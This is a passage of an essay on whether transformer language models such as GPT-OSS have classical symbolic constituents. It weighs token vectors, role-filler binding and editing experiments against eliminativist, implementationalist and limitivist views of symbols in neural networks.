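A common rule for combining nouns with roles may be enough to explain systematic behaviour, even if the nouns have no units of their own. Such a rule would explain why a network that can handle "cats chase dogs" can also handle "dogs chase cats". The tests on withheld pairs are therefore more relevant to Fodor and McLaughlin's question than successful edits, because edits can succeed without a common rule.

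### Constituents in a row of token vectors

Fodor and McLaughlin were writing about networks that put a whole sentence into one vector. A transformer keeps a vector for every token. On Lormand's account, the literal parts of a symbol can be spread out in space, as in writing, or in time, as in speech. A row of token vectors could therefore be a complex symbol with the vectors as its parts.

The input row comes close to meeting the classical definition. In a model that adds no position vectors, such as GPT-OSS, "dogs" starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, and this vector is present whenever the model receives "dogs chase cats". But this only shows that the model receives its input as a row of words, because a bag-of-words model could receive the same row and then ignore the order.

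In later layers, the vector at "dogs" also contains information about the context, so it differs from sentence to sentence. The word can still count as tokened, since two people's handwritten versions of a word also look different. Aydede's account requires only a criterion that assigns each physical token to one type, and tokens of the same type may vary in shape. For vectors, the criterion could be a region of the vector space or the value along certain directions. The edits to GPT-OSS support this for words, because changing a word's own vectors was usually enough to replace it.

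Larger constituents are less clearly tokened. The row has no separate vector for "the polite economists", and GPT-OSS spreads information about grammatical structure over many tokens. In prompts about where people live, matching tags in their vectors link Alice and France. This resembles a page with each statement printed in its own colour. All the words are there, but colour shows which ones belong together, where a formula would use word order or brackets.

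The model uses these separate vectors when its attention heads match a query to a tag and retrieve information from the token that carries it. The word at that token therefore has effects in much the way Fodor and McLaughlin required. A transformer seems to be partly concatenative, because it keeps words apart across tokens but combines a word, its tag and its context within each vector. The vector at a full stop is closest to the case Fodor and McLaughlin discussed, since it contains several words at once. The edits show that decoders respond to individual words in that vector, but they don't show how a language model itself extracts them.

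### Three readings of the 2026 evidence

Smolensky distinguished three views of how symbols relate to neural networks. Eliminativists think that a correct theory of the mind will not need symbolic structures. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, think that a network that explains thought will implement a symbolic program. Smolensky's own view, limitivism, is that symbolic theories are approximations that become accurate under certain conditions, as Newton's physics does for large, slow objects.

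An eliminativist can point out that researchers supplied the roles in the GPT-OSS experiments and chose tasks that simple rules can solve. The role-filler formula also left about a quarter of the variation in GPT-OSS's full-stop vectors unexplained, even for very simple sentences. On this view, the formula usefully summarizes some states, but the real explanation is in the weights and activities. The edits and the withheld pairs are harder to explain this way. If symbolic structure were only a convenient summary, it would be surprising that it correctly predicts what happens when someone moves an adjective, or what the vector for an unseen combination will be.

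For an implementationalist, those successes are the main evidence. GPT-OSS continues to work when fitted role-filler vectors replace its own, and attention heads retrieve words by their tags, much as a program looks up a variable. But if a network implements a program, the program must account for every step, and the experiments describe states much better than the operations between them. Researchers who have traced the operations have found a mixture of methods, including a positional code that blurs in the middle of a long list, where a symbolic program should still distinguish the ninth pair from the tenth.

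Limitivism fits this mixture best. It predicts that symbolic descriptions will be nearly exact on tidy tasks and that the exceptions will follow from the underlying continuous quantities, as the confusion between neighbouring positions seems to. But it is also the easiest view to reconcile with any result, because almost anything counts as approximately symbolic if the approximation can be poor. To make it testable, its proponents have to specify when the approximation will fail.

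The part of each state that the formula misses could provide such a test. McCoy and colleagues left open whether these deviations are useful to the network. If removing them made no difference even on ordinary text, the implementationalist view would gain support. If the network's performance on such text depended mostly on them, the eliminativist would have the better case. Limitivists should expect the deviations to matter predictably, for instance by showing in advance which sentences the model will misread.
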